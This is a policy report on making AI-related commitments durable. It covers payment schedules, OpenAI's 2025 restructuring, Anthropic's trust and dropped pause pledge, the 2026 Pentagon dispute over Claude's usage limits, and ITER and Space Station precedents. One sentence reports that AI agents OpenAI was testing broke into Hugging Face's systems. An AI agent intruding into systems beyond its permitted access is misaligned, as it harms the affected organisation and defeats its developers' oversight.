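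Paying early also makes it hard for the United States to back out when it should. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the plan is useless by the first election, perhaps because the computers it pays for are obsolete or the partner has secretly restarted its programme. A new president could then cancel the remaining $8 billion if payments were yearly, but not if the full sum had been paid at the start. Paying in full at the start would therefore waste an average of $2 billion, a quarter of the $8 billion.

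That $2 billion compares with an average of $5 billion that the partner loses under yearly payments. But this comparison makes early payment look better than it is, because some of the presidents who stop paying will have good reasons, and part of the $5 billion is then a saving. Early payment is most attractive when the plan is simple and its purpose is unlikely to change, so it suits a promise of money better than a promise to buy particular chips for 12 years.

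The United States can keep some control over the partner without leaving that control to the next president. The Treasury could pay the full sum into the fund, and the trustees could release $1 billion a year only while independent inspectors confirmed that the partner was keeping its promise. The agreement should also specify where the money goes if the partner cheats. If it returned to the Treasury, a hostile administration would have a reason to accuse the partner of cheating, so it could instead go to other countries that had made the same promise.

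## Commitments written into AI company charters

A foreign partner that worries a new US administration will drop its predecessor's pledges might prefer a promise from the company that builds the AI, because no president can rewrite a private company's founding documents. The promises in OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018 during Donald Trump's first term, were still on the company's website in September 2026, after two changes of administration. But a company's directors and investors can change its promises at any time, and competition often gives them a reason to.

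### Who can change a company's promise and who can enforce it

Lawyers use "charter" to mean the *certificate of incorporation*, the legal document that creates a corporation and sets out its purpose, its classes of shares and their votes. Stockholders can sue over a breach of it. OpenAI's charter is instead a page of principles on a website, and almost nobody can sue if the company breaches them.

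OpenAI's main business and Anthropic are both *public benefit corporations*, for-profit companies whose charters name a public purpose. Their directors must balance that purpose against stockholders' profits and the interests of people the company affects. Under Delaware law, which governs both companies, only stockholders can sue directors over this duty, not the people who are supposed to benefit. The stockholders who sue must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Judges also defer to directors who made an informed decision and had nothing personal to gain from it.

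Both companies also let an outside body choose directors: a nonprofit foundation at OpenAI and a trust at Anthropic. Each company has a *safety policy* that describes the tests and safeguards it intends to apply to its models.

| Instrument | Who can change it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Published principles | The company's leaders | Almost nobody, though consumer protection officials could treat a false promise as deception |
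| Certificate of incorporation | The board and stockholders, plus anyone with a veto | Stockholders |
| Public benefit status | The board and stockholders | Stockholders with 2%, or $2 million of listed shares |
| Controlling foundation or trust | Whoever its founding documents name | The body itself, by replacing directors, and for a charity the state attorney general |
| Safety policy | The board or managers | The company, and state officials where a statute requires compliance |

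### OpenAI's charter and the 2025 restructuring

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to use its influence over artificial general intelligence (AGI) for everyone's benefit. The charter defines AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI also made an unusual pledge of restraint, promising to stop competing with and start helping any other project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

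OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is close enough and careful enough for the clause to apply, but its *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the clause as a safeguard, together with a cap on what investors could earn. OpenAI introduced the cap in 2019, when it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their investment, and the nonprofit would receive any profits beyond investors' caps.

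In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to free the business from the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, pressed it to reconsider, and it completed a revised plan on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control, but the plan removed the profit caps. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the foundation's stake at 26%, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft received roughly 27%, and employees and other investors received the remaining 47%. The foundation will get extra shares if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years.

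According to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) from Not For Private Gain, a campaign by critics of the plan, the nonprofit previously owned about 2% of the business and had a right to the profits above the caps. The new arrangement leaves the foundation much richer if OpenAI becomes an ordinary success, but probably worse off if AI produces the enormous profits for which OpenAI designed the caps. Those profits matter most to a benefit-sharing pledge. The critics also worry that the extra shares give the foundation a reason to favour speed over caution.

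The foundation holds a special class of shares that lets it alone appoint the directors of the business, and also remove them. Stockholders voting together, including the foundation, can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If the foundation votes its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the other shares have to support the removal for it to pass. That threshold would fall to 74% if sales and new issues reduced the foundation's stake to 10%. The foundation would still choose the replacements.

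### The attorneys general's conditions

Voters in Delaware and California elect their attorneys general midway through a presidential term, and the president can't dismiss them. Delaware's attorney general represents "all of humanity" in OpenAI's case, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). That includes people abroad, but a foreign government has no right to enforce the conditions itself, so it would have to persuade the attorney general to act.

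The conditions are fairly strong on safety. Directors of the business may consider only the mission, not profits, when they decide safety and security matters. The foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can attend the business's board meetings but cannot be one of its directors.

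OpenAI also agreed to give California 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to a change of mission, a sale of control or a reduction in its right to appoint directors. The notice gives the attorney general time to examine the plan and go to court, but not a veto. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a San Francisco court hears disputes, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing.

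The promise to help a safer rival has much weaker protection. OpenAI agreed to publish the charter as the principles that the business will follow, but it did not put the promise into the certificate of incorporation. Not For Private Gain concluded that the promise therefore does not legally bind the business. In April 2026, Altman (2026), who runs OpenAI, set out five principles for the company in *Our principles* without repeating the promise. He expected periods of collaboration with other AGI projects to solve safety problems before going further, and said OpenAI would be open about any change in its principles. Not For Private Gain (2026) found the original promise still online that September and asked the company to explain how it would keep it. The question is no longer remote, because Altman had said he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the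 year.

The conditions do not set how much OpenAI must share with other countries. The foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion over a year, mostly in areas such as health and protection against AI risks, but it chooses the causes.

Robert Weissman, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony in May 2026 is some evidence against this. He said his committee had formally requested delays to models twice and had met no resistance, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays.

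But two months later, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Not For Private Gain questioned whether anyone had told the committee about earlier security failures. It found no public evidence that the foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing the business. Every foundation director except Kolter also sat on the business's board. OpenAI had until late October to name a second director who would serve only the foundation, but had not done so by September.

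OpenAI's nonprofit had more legal power in November 2023, when its board fired Altman. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the board brought him back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. A board that halted a valuable model today might face the same threat.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gave its outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove a majority of the company's directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its planned share offering. The trust is meant to have five members, who choose their own successors. Anthropic says the members own no shares in the company and do not share in its profits. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust can't dismiss the chief executive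 directly, but the directors it chooses could.

Anthropic's seven founders will hold a separate special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder who remains has one vote on how to use the share. An investor who bought every ordinary voting share would have only 49.9% of the votes on these matters.

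But other people may be able to overrule the trust. In an earlier version of the structure, a large enough majority of investors could remove the trustees. The critique *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not published the details, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the trust could do anything investors disliked. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads the 2026 filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If so, the trust is better protected from outside investors than from the people who run the company.

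One argument for letting somebody overrule the trustees comes from the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) describes it as the only earlier company with guardians of this kind. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, an independent board kept responsibility for its social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. Unilever then sold the Israeli business to a local company that kept selling in the territory. The article concludes that the guardians hurt investors and defeated their own aims. The more common worry is that guardians will do too little, because investors, founders and employees who own shares all press them to put profit first.

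The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that once most of Anthropic's founders have left, their special share will disappear and directors will serve staggered three-year terms. With staggered terms, new stockholders will need longer to replace the directors they elect. This could help a promise survive for a decade, but only if the directors still believe in it.

### The pledge to pause that Anthropic dropped

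In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. A rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026 removed that promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, told TIME that stopping alone would not help anyone if competitors continued. This is a serious argument, because if only the most careful developer stops, less careful companies may build the most powerful systems and influence the rules for everyone. In the same article, Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, worried that without firm thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment when the company had to act.

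The rewrite also weakened the pledge for the situations where a partner would need it most. A company can pause more easily when it has a comfortable lead. Anthropic no longer promises to stop when the race is close, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Nobody outside the company had a clear right to prevent the change, and the trust did not prevent it, though the trustees may have agreed with it.

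Anthropic could answer its own objection by promising to pause if named competitors accepted the same limit and outside inspectors could check all of them. That promise would be worth more than a general statement of support for coordination. According to thezvi's reading of the filing, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort.

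A law can make a safety policy enforceable, but this may lead the company to promise less. California penalises a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework. Not For Private Gain found that the framework OpenAI published for this law in May 2026 was narrower than its existing policy. Among other things, it left out the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches critical capabilities. OpenAI paused some training and testing that summer as its Astra model approached critical capabilities in hacking, so a company may hold back without a legal duty, but a partner can't count on it.

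### The Windfall Clause

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the *Windfall Clause*, a binding agreement that an AI company would sign in advance, promising to give away part of its annual profits if they became very large relative to the world's total economic output. They illustrated it with bands like those of an income tax, where each rate applies only to the profits within its band.

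Take world output of $120 trillion a year, roughly today's level, and a company that earns $2 trillion in profit. It would pay as follows:

| Profit as a share of world output | Profit in this band | Rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | $120 billion | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | $1,080 billion | 1% | $10.8 billion |
| 1% to 10% | $800 billion | 20% | $160 billion |
| Above 10% | $0 | 50% | $0 |
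| Total | $2,000 billion | | $170.8 billion |

The company would give away about 8.5% of its profit and keep more than $1.8 trillion. With a profit of $1 trillion, it would give away only $8.8 billion, less than 1%. A company would therefore give away little under the clause unless AI made it far more profitable than any company has been so far.

That remoteness is also why a company might sign. If directors saw a one-in-a-thousand chance of earning $2 trillion in a given year, the expected payment for that year would be about $171 million, and the company could win goodwill from governments and employees immediately. The promise would become very expensive once the windfall looked likely. OpenAI's profit caps were similar, and the company removed them before the nonprofit received any money from them. A contract with the intended recipients would be harder to abandon, since a new board could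 not cancel it without their consent.

The contract would have to define profit carefully. Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, but $72.4 billion of that came from changes in the estimated value of notes and other financial instruments. In the second quarter it made an operating profit of $974 million. A company could also avoid payments by reinvesting its earnings or moving them to a subsidiary. If one company earned a tenth of the world's output, any court might struggle to make it pay.

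Handing over shares early avoids some of these problems. Kahawatungu reported that 5% of Anthropic's shares will go to an "Anthropic Public Benefit Fund". At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected, the stake would be worth $75 billion. The shares would gain value if Anthropic prospered, and the fund would not have to argue each year about how much profit the company made. Whether other countries would benefit depends on who controls the fund's spending.

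### Selling shares to the public

Anthropic (2026) applied in October to sell shares on the Nasdaq exchange. The founders' votes and the trust's appointments would limit new investors' influence. Anthropic also warned investors that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities. That warning should help the directors if a stockholder sues them for holding back a dangerous model.

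A listing would also make it easier to sue directors who neglect the public purpose. At Anthropic's last private valuation of $965 billion, the 2% stake needed to sue would cost more than $19 billion. After a listing, $2 million of shares would be enough, which an advocacy group or even a foreign government could afford. The plaintiff would still have to persuade a judge that the directors had failed to balance the interests at all, and stockholders might also have a case if directors neglected profits.

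Anthropic's obligations to its suppliers may weaken a restraint pledge more than its new investors do. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by thezvi, put the company's cloud computing commitments at about $450 billion over seven to ten years, or $45 billion to $64 billion a year, and said that it can't cancel most of them. During a six-month pause in training, Anthropic would owe $22 billion to $32 billion for computing power. It could survive the pause, because it could use much of that capacity to serve existing customers and had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, but every new contract of this kind makes stopping more expensive.

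OpenAI is reportedly planning its own public offering for 2027 or sooner. An observer quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement because the structure was lowering the share price. The attorneys general could refuse. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the foundation's power over directors and the safety committee's contractual rights will survive the offering.

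A hostile president would still need other means to change any of these documents. Federal officials can pressure a company through contracts and regulation, as they did with Anthropic in 2026 after objecting to its limits on how customers could use its models. A president with the support of Congress could go further, because federal law can override Delaware corporate law and California's agreement with OpenAI.

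A country that gives up its own frontier AI programme should therefore ask the company for a contract as well as a charter. The contract could commit the company to provide a fixed amount of computing power or money, name the country as a party and send disputes to arbitration abroad. It could also forbid changes without the country's consent and bind any company that buys the business. If a later board broke the contract, the country could claim damages and try to collect them from the company's property outside the United States. Such a contract suits a promise of money or computing power better than a promise to pause, since damages can't undo the training of a dangerous model.

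## Anthropic's usage limits and the US government in 2026

In 2026 Donald Trump's administration severely penalised Anthropic for a restraint pledge, although no president can rewrite the company's charter. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label no American company had received before. Anthropic has kept both limits. It has lost its Pentagon work, won one lawsuit and so far lost another.

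### The demand for "all lawful uses"

Military and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic allowed defence users to do more than the public could, including offensive hacking, but its terms always excluded the two uses. These exclusions were only contractual promises, since Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do or switch off a model it had delivered.

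In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but not these two. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him three days to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would label the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

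Amodei publicly refused two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (the administration's name for the Defense Department), Amodei (2026) gave a different reason for each limit. He thought the law had fallen behind the technology, because officials can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He accepted that the country might one day need fully autonomous weapons but didn't think current models were reliable enough to control them. He also pointed out that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

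On 27 February, about an hour before the deadline, Trump used social media to announce the federal ban, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase Claude out. Hegseth then announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Several agencies blocked Claude the same day. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, four days after announcing it.

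### Who should decide how the military uses AI

Hegseth argued that Anthropic wanted a veto over military operations, and that such decisions belong to the president and the public, not to "unelected tech executives". Voters can replace a president and Congress can ban a weapon, but neither chose Anthropic's directors. Commanders also need to know before an operation that their software will do what they ask. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told the California court that Anthropic's leaders had suggested the Pentagon call them in real time when it wanted an exception to a limit. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation, though Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection to that use.

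Anthropic agreed that the Pentagon makes military decisions and may buy AI from whomever it likes. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost while the department moved to another provider. He said the limits concerned broad types of use, and that Anthropic did not want to take part in decisions about particular operations.

The government's argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to replace a supplier whose terms it dislikes, but a much weaker reason to punish that supplier's dealings with everyone else, because electing a president does not oblige a company to sell him whatever he wants. Anthropic's argument about surveillance also has a weakness. If the law has fallen behind, Congress should update it, and until it does, a private company is setting the rule for its own customers.

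The two sides still describe the limits differently. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael told CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms also rule out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. Amodei's statements mention only the two uses.

### Two lawsuits with opposite results

Anthropic sued twice on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws. Section 3252, from 2010, lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems. Section 4713, from 2018, gives a similar power, and a company has 60 days to challenge its use directly in the D.C. Circuit (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

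Judge Rita Lin heard the first case in San Francisco. On 26 March, 27 days after Trump's announcement, she suspended his ban, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the designation under Section 3252. Five months later she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that officials had punished the company for criticising them, which violated the First Amendment, and had denied it a chance to respond first. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, and she held that Anthropic did not fit that definition. The law also gave Hegseth no power over contractors' unrelated business.

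The government's conduct hurt its case in that court. Its whole rationale for the designation came from a four-page memo by Michael, who complained, among other things, that Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a possible contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The government also backed away from Michael's claim that Anthropic might have a hidden way into military systems. Even so, Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

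The D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation under Section 4713 while it heard the second case. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's reasoning, which weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war. On 25 September a panel upheld the designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to prevent the model from doing national security work. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) also quotes the majority's view that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

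The wording of the two laws explains part of the difference. Section 4713 covers "any person" who could disrupt or manipulate the technology, so the government does not have to show malice, according to PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the majority had read the word "manipulate" too broadly.

But the courts also disagreed about why Hegseth acted. Lin thought he was retaliating for Anthropic's public statements, while the D.C. Circuit majority thought he was responding to its refusal to accept the contract terms. The majority relied on Anthropic's admission that it trains Claude to refuse some requests. Lin stressed that the two limits existed only as written terms and that the Pentagon tests each model before using it.

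Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the D.C. Circuit's reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic. Seventeen former national security officials told the court that no company could keep a safety commitment if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to a designation. They also warned that "this and future administrations" could punish companies that fell out of favour, as MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports.

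On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). In the climate grants case, the full court took 11 months to overturn a panel's decision, a pace that would give Anthropic its answer in August 2027.

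Much of the practical damage will have happened by then. The Pentagon can keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in their Pentagon work, although other agencies may still buy it. In September, officials expected to move all classified work off Claude by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael said in November that the military no longer used Claude for "war activities".

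Anthropic survived the loss. It had told the California court that the full set of bans could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, yet its share offering in November raised $81.3 billion, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. But Lin's order had blocked the broadest ban since March, so the offering doesn't show that a company could withstand a boycott by every military contractor. A smaller developer might have given in before a judge could act.

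### The June ban on foreign access to Mythos and Fable

In February the government objected to Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon's use of its technology. In June it ordered the company to withhold two models from foreigners. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes these events.

In April Anthropic released Mythos, a model that is very good at finding security flaws, to a small group of companies and agencies so they could repair their own systems. In early June, after weeks of negotiation, it offered the European Union access. On 12 June the administration used export controls to bar anyone who wasn't a US national from two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban covered foreign employees of American companies and security teams in allied countries. Anthropic suspended both models for all users the next day.

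Two weeks later the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions altogether. Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide the next day and began working with the government to extend Mythos to more organisations, including some abroad.

The government had a serious reason for caution, since criminals or hostile states could use the same abilities to attack computer systems. But Chatham House argues that shutting out foreign safety institutes and allies also weakens joint work on shared threats. The reversal after 18 days suggests officials had not decided how to weigh these risks.

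The episode was short, but it is worrying for a country that has accepted a company's promise of access. Anthropic was willing to serve the EU, yet the EU lost access within days of the offer. This happened without an election or a vote in Congress, and the EU had no time to prepare.

A contract with the company would not solve this problem by itself, because contracts commonly excuse a company from delivering what its government has forbidden. The partner should insist on a clause that requires the company to pay whenever an export rule blocks access. If the company had promised $100 million of access a year, for example, it would owe about $4.9 million for an 18-day ban. That would provide some compensation, but it would not help a hospital that needed the model to repair its systems during the ban.

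### How rival companies responded

OpenAI and the Pentagon announced a deal on the day Trump banned Anthropic. In a leaked message to staff, Amodei dismissed the deal's safeguards as "safety theater", and he later apologised for the message's tone. By June the Pentagon was also testing models from Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

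OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts contain limits much like Anthropic's. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes a July statement in which the company ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Such limits are hard to reconcile with Hegseth's remark to Anthropic in February that other suppliers had never raised its concerns, and with a national security directive of 5 June, which told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that restrict government use.

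One possible explanation is that the Pentagon believes OpenAI's limits forbid only what the law already forbids; another is that it expects to decide for itself whether a use breaks them. In either case, a partner should not treat similar wording as proof of similar restraint. A limit is worth much more if the supplier can refuse a use that the government considers lawful.

Some employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting the company in the D.C. Circuit, and so did several technology trade associations. The Pentagon still found other suppliers.

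Suppose, using invented figures, that Anthropic refuses a military use and the Pentagon can turn to three other companies. If each independently has an 80% chance of refusing too, the chance that all three refuse is 51%. If Anthropic's punishment frightens them and each one's chance of refusing drops to 50%, that falls to about 13%. One company's refusal can still cause delay, as the Pentagon needed about seven months to move its classified work. But a lasting restraint pledge needs a rule that covers every supplier. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses of AI.

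### What the government can do to an AI company

The administration used or threatened seven measures against Anthropic in 2026, and could take most of them without a new law.

| Measure | What happened in 2026 | New law needed? | Court rulings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to buy | Hegseth required "any lawful use" clauses | No | Lin left the Pentagon free to choose its supplier |
| Designation under Section 3252 | Hegseth excluded Anthropic from sensitive military systems | No, if the company fits the definition | Lin ruled it unlawful |
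| Designation under Section 4713 | Hegseth barred Claude from Pentagon work, including contractors' | No | The D.C. Circuit upheld it, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |
| Ban on contractors' unrelated business | Hegseth announced it online | Yes, on Lin's reading | Lin ruled that it exceeded his authority |
| Ban across all agencies | Trump announced it online | Probably, and no law could excuse retaliation for speech | Lin ruled it unlawful retaliation |
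| Export control | The administration barred foreigners from two models for 18 days | No | None known |
| Defense Production Act | Hegseth threatened to use it | Unclear | None, since he did not use it |

Export control may be the hardest of these measures to challenge. Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 export control law from the usual rules that let companies challenge agency actions in court. A company could still argue that a ban violated the Constitution, but it would probably have to show more than poor reasoning or a skipped procedure. A foreign government that lost access would be in an even weaker position.

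The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to put defence orders ahead of other customers. It is unclear whether he could use it to make a company supply a model for a purpose it has always refused, or retrain the model to stop declining certain tasks. Compelling a company to resume training after a voluntary pause would be even harder, since its engineers could resign. Most of the act's powers lapse unless Congress periodically renews them, so the new majorities could demand limits on its use against AI developers as a condition of the next renewal.

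Anthropic had little trouble establishing standing, because it was losing contracts and customers. It also had enough money to pursue two cases at once. Its experience suggests that a rich company can keep a restraint pledge against the wishes of a president acting alone, if it can do without government business. A president acting with Congress could do much more, such as writing the contractor ban into law, and the company would then have to rely on the Constitution.

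Congress could instead protect such pledges by amending Section 4713, perhaps through the annual defence act, so that a usage limit a supplier has openly disclosed does not count as a supply chain risk. The Pentagon could still refuse to buy from that supplier, but it would need other evidence of danger to stop contractors from using the supplier's products in their Pentagon work.

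## Jointly owned science facilities: ITER, the Space Station and CERN

A foreign government can also try to hold the United States to a promise by building something with it that neither can easily run alone. Scientists have shared facilities this way for decades, and some proposals for AI computing centres shared between allies are modelled on these facilities. Two of the largest are ITER, a fusion reactor under construction in France, and the International Space Station. The United States has stayed in ITER through four changes of president and in the station through five. But Congress has left ITER short of money several times. In 1993, against President Bill Clinton's wishes, it cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas that had attracted little foreign money.

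### ITER's members and their way out

ITER is an experiment to find out whether fusing hydrogen atoms can become a practical source of energy. The European Union pays almost half of the construction cost, and China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States pay about 9% each.

The United States helped start ITER in the 1980s but left in 1998, citing high cost estimates, according to MRS Bulletin's *U.S. Rejoins International Fusion Program* (2003). ITER was then only a design, so the other members lost US funding but no components. They continued with a smaller machine planned at about half the price. George W. Bush announced on 30 January 2003 that the United States would rejoin. By November his energy secretary had made ITER the department's top priority among future science facilities, according to a National Academies history.

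Leaving ITER again would be harder for the United States. The present agreement took effect on 24 October 2007 and runs for 35 years. Under its text, in the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006), no member could give notice of withdrawal for the first ten years, and the EU, as host, can never leave. Withdrawal takes effect at the end of the financial year after the one in which a member gives notice. If a president gave notice on 20 January 2029, US membership would end on 31 December 2030. The United States would still owe its full share of the construction cost and, if it left after operations began, a share of the cost of dismantling the reactor.

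The other members would struggle to collect that debt. They can ask for talks and mediation, but a dispute goes to arbitration only if both sides agree. The agreement also excuses members from transferring technology where their own export controls forbid it, so a government could hold back some parts without leaving the agreement or breaching it.

Parts matter more than cash at ITER, where components make up more than 80% of the estimated cost, according to *National Academies Panel Warns Against US Withdrawal From ITER* (2018), from the American Institute of Physics (AIP). The Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025) reports that the United States is responsible for 12 systems and had delivered 60% of its planned hardware by May 2024. A president could not easily take back hardware that is already in France. But the reactor also needs an American cooling system, due around 2029, and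 American equipment to process its exhaust, due in 2030. ITER's spokesman told AIP that other members couldn't feasibly take over the American parts, because a company often needs years to qualify to build them.

Dividing the work among partners is also one reason for ITER's delays, according to the Congressional Research Service. The first schedule had experiments starting in 2020, and the reactor is now due to be fully operational in 2039.

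### The years when Congress underpaid

The ten-year ban on leaving did not secure US funding. Bush had asked for $160 million for ITER in fiscal 2008. In December 2007, two months after the agreement took effect, Congress provided "$0 for the U.S. contribution to ITER" and $10.7 million for related research, according to AIP's *Senator Alexander Warns of $750 Million ITER Default* (2008).

Nobody in Congress had objected to ITER. *US falters on commitments to international science projects* (Physics Today, 2008) reports that congressional leaders had to trim their spending bills to meet Bush's limits, and retaliated by cutting science programmes he favoured. Senator Lamar Alexander warned that the country might owe $750 million for defaulting, though that figure does not appear in the agreement's articles. In a letter published by PPPL (2008), the Energy Department assured ITER that the United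 States was "firmly committed" to its obligations.

The United States paid no cash in fiscal 2016 or 2017 either, which left $65 million outstanding. Its supply of parts fell about $50 million short in 2017. Senate appropriators wanted to quit ITER, but the House insisted on funding it. The American project office laid off 17 contractors and put what money it had into the parts that ITER needed soonest.

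Donald Trump has kept the United States in ITER but tried to cut its funding sharply. ITER was not among the 66 international bodies that he told his agencies to leave in January 2026. The Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Fusion Energy Sciences Budget Request* asked for $77.5 million, down from $200 million, while officials reassessed how ITER fits into American fusion policy. The Republican Congress provided $170.7 million. The department's *Science FY 2027 Congressional Justification* requested $77.5 million again for fiscal 2027. A US government budget document called ITER "overbudget" and proposed spending the savings on fusion technology at home. Congress had not settled the 2027 figure by early December.

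Trump's figure of $77.5 million a year would hollow out the US commitment to ITER. The Energy Department expects the American share to cost $6.5 billion in all, and about $3 billion of that remained unfunded after fiscal 2026, ignoring inflation. At that rate, the United States would need almost 39 years to pay the remainder. The current plan is to finish in 2040, and the agreement expires in 2042 unless the members extend it.

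Robert Aymar, a former head of ITER, partly blamed the Constitution for such defaults, because no Congress can order a later one to spend money. Albrecht Wagner, who ran a German accelerator laboratory, was not convinced. He told Physics Today that Germany also budgets every year or two, but its parliamentary committees negotiate with the affected agencies before cutting their funding. Wagner seems right that yearly budgets don't have to lead to defaults, but a foreign partner can't write a legislature's habits into an agreement.

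### The International Space Station

The station's partners had to decide whether it was legally one spacecraft or several (Zhukov, 1999). They chose several. Under the 1998 agreement between the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and the European partners, each partner owns the modules it supplies and keeps legal authority over them.

The modules don't work separately, though. American solar arrays produce most of the electricity, including some that the Russian side uses. Russian engines have provided most of the boosts that raise the station's orbit, which sinks because of drag from the thin upper atmosphere. If the United States left and shut down its equipment, Japan and Europe would still own their laboratories but couldn't use them, because the laboratories depend on that equipment for power and cooling.

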